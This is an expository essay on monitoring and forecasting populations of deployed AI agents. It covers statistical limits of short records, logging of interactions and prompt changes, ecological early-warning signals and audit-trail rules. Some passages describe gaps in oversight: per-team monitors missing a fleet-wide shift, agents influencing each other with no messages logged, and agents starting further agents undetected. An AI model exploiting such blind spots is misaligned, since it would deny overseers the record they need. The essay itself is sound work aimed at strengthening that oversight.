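The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle worked out how complicated a system a record of a given length can reveal. Complexity here means the system's dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe its motion. An analyst estimates it by counting how many pairs of moments in the record lie close together. In D dimensions, only a fraction of about ρ^D of the pairs lie within a distance ρ of each other, where ρ is a fraction of the system's whole range. N observations give about N²/2 pairs. If none of them is close, the method has nothing to count, so N²ρ^D must be at least about 1. Hence

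D ≤ 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, a common choice, the limit is 2 log₁₀ N.

| Record | Observations | Highest dimension detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Median ecological record | 50 | 3.4 |
| Moltbook, daily for eight months | 253 | 4.8 |
| Plankton tank | 690 | 5.7 |
| A million observations | 1,000,000 | 12 |

A short record can make a system look simpler than it is. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) tested the method on a simulated system with a dimension of 6.9. With 500 observations the estimate was between 5.6 and 5.9, and it approached the true value only with more data. The limit is approximate, since a larger ρ would raise it somewhat.

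Forecasting from similar past moments takes more data than detection. It needs very roughly 10^D observations for D dimensions, so a million would be enough for six dimensions but not for 12. Estimating Lyapunov exponents is also demanding. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls the estimates unstable because they depend heavily on the analyst's settings, as well as on noise and the length of the record. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) says traditional methods would need at least 10¹⁴ observations for one simulated system with 20 variables. Its own method needed about 10⁵, which a busy platform could supply, though real data would be noisier.

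Recording more often gets around the limit only up to a point, because two values recorded a second apart are nearly the same. Conditions also have to stay the same throughout the record. In the five weeks that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, Moltbook's instruction files never went more than 11 days without a change. An hourly record of 11 days has 264 points, too few to detect five dimensions. For most deployed populations, the main constraint will be how long conditions stay the same, and the solution is to collect many short records under known conditions instead of a single long one.

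### Connections between agents

When Baumann and Starnini ignored differences in how many contacts each agent had, their forecasts of how far a post would spread were wrong by an average of 14 percentage points. A monitor therefore needs at least a count of each agent's contacts, which it can get by recording the sender and recipients of every message. Some test environments already log this. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), messages in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, carry a record of their origin, so an investigator can reconstruct what led to what. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes also logging failures of interaction, such as lost messages, conflicting instructions and handoffs that time out.

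Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of buying agents that all choose the cheapest supplier. The supplier raises its price in response, the agents all move to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. A message log would be empty, so the monitor also has to record the prices, rankings and news that the agents read.

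Someone also has to combine the records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a company with 45 customer-service agents in three teams of 15, each team with its own monitoring system. If a model update raises every agent's refund rate by half its normal standard deviation, no single agent stands out. A team's average rises by 0.5 × √15, or 1.9 standard deviations of that average, which is still below the usual alarm level of three. The average of all 45 rises by 0.5 × √45, or 3.4, which is enough to set off the alarm. This assumes that the agents otherwise vary independently. Agents that share a model may not, in which case pooling the records would help less.

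### Models, prompts and rules

A fitted response function is valid only for the model and prompt it was fitted to. Monitoring therefore needs to record every change of model version, system prompt, available tools, memory settings or platform rules, with its date. Without this record, a forecaster who sees posts rise by 160 per cent in a week, as they did on Moltbook in late February, cannot tell whether the rules changed or the agents began to affect one another differently.

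Monitoring would need to record more than the name of the model each agent uses. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents built on the same system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. Agents can also start further agents, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when one has done so, so even the number of agents may be uncertain.

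This log of changes is probably the item on the list most worth keeping, because it takes up almost no space and the forecaster can use it to see which parts of the record still apply.

### Experiments that animals do not allow

Researchers can easily put the same question to an agent 200 times, which ecologists cannot do with animals. If an agent makes a choice with probability p, the standard error of the estimate of p after n queries is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near one half, nine queries give an error of 0.17, 200 give 0.035 and 2,500 give 0.01. Near a tipping point, 2,500 queries may be necessary.

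The monitor can also rerun a copy of the population to see how much the outcome varies by chance. The standard error of an outcome's estimated probability is at most 0.25 with four runs and at most 0.05 with 100. Perturbing the same copies would show which small changes affect the outcome.

Deployed populations are hard to copy. The agents may belong to thousands of owners, and copying each agent requires its prompt, memory and tools as they were at a given moment. Chan and colleagues note that deployers may have chosen not to store what their agents read, to respect users' privacy. Companies retire old model versions, and commercial services do not repeat their answers exactly, even at a temperature of zero. The monitor also cannot restart the customers, websites and rival firms that the agents deal with. In practice, a copy would contain a sample of the agents and a simulated outside world,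 and the monitor would have to check it against the real population before relying on it.

### Early warning signals

A population close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation rises, and disturbances accumulate, so variance rises too. Ecologists call these increases early warning signals. They are appealing because detecting them requires only a record of the population, without a model of how it works.

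Suppose 1,000 agents with a majority force of 1.5 have settled on one opinion, and a series of prompt changes gradually biases them against it. The table gives the values implied by the conformity model that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language-model agents.

| Bias against the majority opinion | Collective opinion | Autocorrelation between rounds | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.021 |
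| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.035 |
| 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

The majority collapses at a bias of just under 0.14, and both signals rise well before that. But an autocorrelation r estimated from n rounds has a standard error of about √((1 − r²)/n), so telling 0.55 from 0.71 requires about 200 rounds at each level of bias.

Only one study, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appears to have looked for such a signal among language-model agents. Its agents work in shared factories, help or attack one another, and disappear if they run out of resources. The researchers used prompts to steer half the agents away from a particular value, such as benevolence. They then measured the autocorrelation of the population's size from one simulated day to the next, and estimated the gap between the size at which the population settles and the size below which it collapses.

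| Agents steered away from | Autocorrelation | Gap, in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
| Power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

The communities rank as the theory predicts, with the highest autocorrelation in the most fragile one. But Zhang and colleagues compared separate communities under fixed conditions, using only runs that did not collapse. A monitor would have to track the signal as it rose in a single community approaching collapse, which they did not do. The differences between communities are also small. By the same formula, distinguishing 0.985 from 0.958 in a single record would take about 600 observations, and distinguishing 0.985 from 0.989 would take about 13,000.

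### The record in lakes and beehives

The warning signals have sometimes worked in nature. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had gradually added predatory fish to a lake and seen the signals more than a year before its food web finished changing. But they were causing the change, so they knew it was coming. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found few transitions of the kind the theory describes. Most of the signals did no better than chance.

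The latest test, by Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, November 2026), is also discouraging. The test covered ten honey bee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a collapsing hive above a healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Rising variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. Rising autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in the average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66.

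Ten hives are too few to rank the signals with confidence, but the researchers' simulations support the same conclusion. The signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and a one-year record gave no lasting signal however often they sampled it. Temperature was also a poor measure of a colony's strength, because in some hives it held steady while the number of bees fell. Monitoring of AI agents would have the same problem if it tracked the number of posts because they were easy to count, rather than the number of agents still doing useful work.

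### Better signals

A rising trend in variance is weak evidence by itself that a tipping point is near. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that the usual trend score can be close to its maximum when the noise is growing and no tipping point is near. Masuda's method instead checks whether the variance is accelerating towards infinity, as it should near a tipping point, or just rising in a straight line. It raised the alarm in time in all 100 simulations of one system. Its estimates of where the tipping point lay were only moderately accurate, and those made at the earliest alarms put it much closer than it was. The method used 100 samples at each of up to 50 settings, as many as 5,000 in all, and conditions had to stay constant while it collected each set of 100.

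Agent populations may offer a shortcut because many members can be observed at once. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) measured the variance across a network's members in a single snapshot. The raw variance was unreliable because well-connected members differ from the rest even when no tipping point is near. Subtracting each member's normal value solved most of the problem, and the signal still worked when they left out up to 80 per cent of the members.

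Monitoring a few well-chosen agents may be enough. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated linked oscillators and found that four well-chosen ones out of 100 gave nearly as good a warning as all 100 on some measures. But they first had to record all 100 to choose the four. The method of Bandara and colleagues also needs data from when the population was far from any tipping point, which is a good reason to start recording early. Neither study used language-model agents.

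### Switches that give no warning

Some changes happen without any slowing down. An unbiased group of 50 agents with a majority force of 1.5 switches sides by chance after several thousand rounds on average. Conditions stay the same throughout, so the group's variance and autocorrelation should not rise beforehand. Small groups can also switch early when a real tipping point is approaching. At a bias of 0.13, the typical deviation for 50 agents would be about 0.26, and the point of no return is only 0.20 away, so the group would probably switch before the bias reached its critical value.

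Sudden shocks and rapid changes in conditions may not produce a warning signal, as Proverbio and colleagues explain. For agents, such a change could be a new model version or a rewritten prompt. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that even when a system with several interacting variables approaches a tipping point gradually, the usual signals may appear only very close to it. Someone monitoring agents could reasonably treat a warning as a reason to look more closely, but the absence of one is not evidence of safety.

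### What existing rules collect

Chan and colleagues propose three measures that would supply much of the data: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The data is scattered, they explain, because the company that runs an agent can generally see everything it produces, while a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. When users assemble and run their own agents, the firm that rents out the computers may be the only other party able to observe those agents. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list network effects and destabilising feedback among the dangers of agent populations, and observe that most safety work still concerns single systems. Logs designed for single systems could record each agent's actions thoroughly but omit what it had seen other agents do.

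Financial markets come closest to a full record. After the Flash Crash of 2010, US regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission then ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options and links them to customers across exchanges. European rules go further in one respect, requiring trading firms to state in their transaction reports which algorithm made a decision. But the identifier doesn't show which language model the algorithm runs on, what news the algorithm read, or when somebody rewrote its prompt.

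Outside finance, the rules require less record-keeping. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and the companies involved must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union, far more than a site like Moltbook has. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to report serious ones. Companies file these reports after something has gone wrong, but a forecaster also needs records of uneventful weeks to compare with the bad ones.

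### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Storage would cost little if each entry were short. If a million agents each took 100 actions a day, and each entry used 200 bytes to record the time, agent, model version, type of action and source, the record would grow by 20 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Adding 20,000 bytes of text that the agent had read to each entry would raise the total to about 2 terabytes a day. Staff, security and making different companies' records compatible would cost much more than the disks. The Consolidated Audit Trail has cost roughly $200 million a year to run.

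The lean record is also better for privacy, but it still carries some risk because a list of who dealt with whom can reveal a medical problem or a planned merger. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring individual investors' names and addresses in the audit trail because of the risk of a leak. Chan and colleagues warn that collecting such data can also concentrate power in whoever holds it. For many forecasts, the monitor could receive hourly totals from each company instead of individual records, broken down by model version and number of contacts.

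Companies will not want to disclose their prompts. A partial solution is for each company to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The monitor could then tell when a prompt had changed without seeing its contents. To find out whether the change was important, the monitor would need permission to query the agent before and after it.

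### Scoring the forecasts

Collecting the data is worthwhile only if somebody checks whether it improves the forecasts. Each forecast should specify its variable, its date and a probability or range, and the forecaster should lodge it before the outcome is known. The score then compares its error with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and one no better than the baseline scores 0. In the combination that Itkin singled out, the model with neighbours' opinions had an error of 0.53 and the one that ignored interaction had an error of 0.17, which gives the first a skill of −2.1 against the second. Persistence is usually hard to beat at short range and the long-run average at long range, so both should serve as baselines.

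For rare events such as crashes, the percentage of correct forecasts is misleading. If a market crashes in 10 weeks out of 100, a forecaster who never predicts a crash is right 90 per cent of the time. A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a crash and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 10 per cent scores 0.090. Another forecaster says 50 per cent in 12 of the weeks, six of which have a crash, and 4.5 per cent in the other 88, four of which do. This second set of forecasts is useful even though none of them is certain. It scores 0.068, which is 24 per cent lower than always saying 10 per cent and is reported as a skill of 0.24.

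If a forecast beats the baseline 60 per cent of the time, it takes about 100 independent comparisons to show that this is not just luck. If each forecast reaches ten rounds ahead and the forecasts do not overlap, that means 1,000 rounds under unchanged conditions. This takes 17 hours if the agents complete a round every minute, and almost three years if they complete one a day. The monitor should repeat the test for several distances ahead and report the furthest one at which the forecast still clearly beats the baseline. It should start a new count after any change of model or rules.

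Some forecasts should stay sealed until the date they cover has passed. Agents that read a forecast may act on it, and its score would then reflect both the forecaster's skill and the effect of publication. If the monitor published half its forecasts, chosen at random, and sealed the rest, the difference between the two groups' scores would show how large that effect is.
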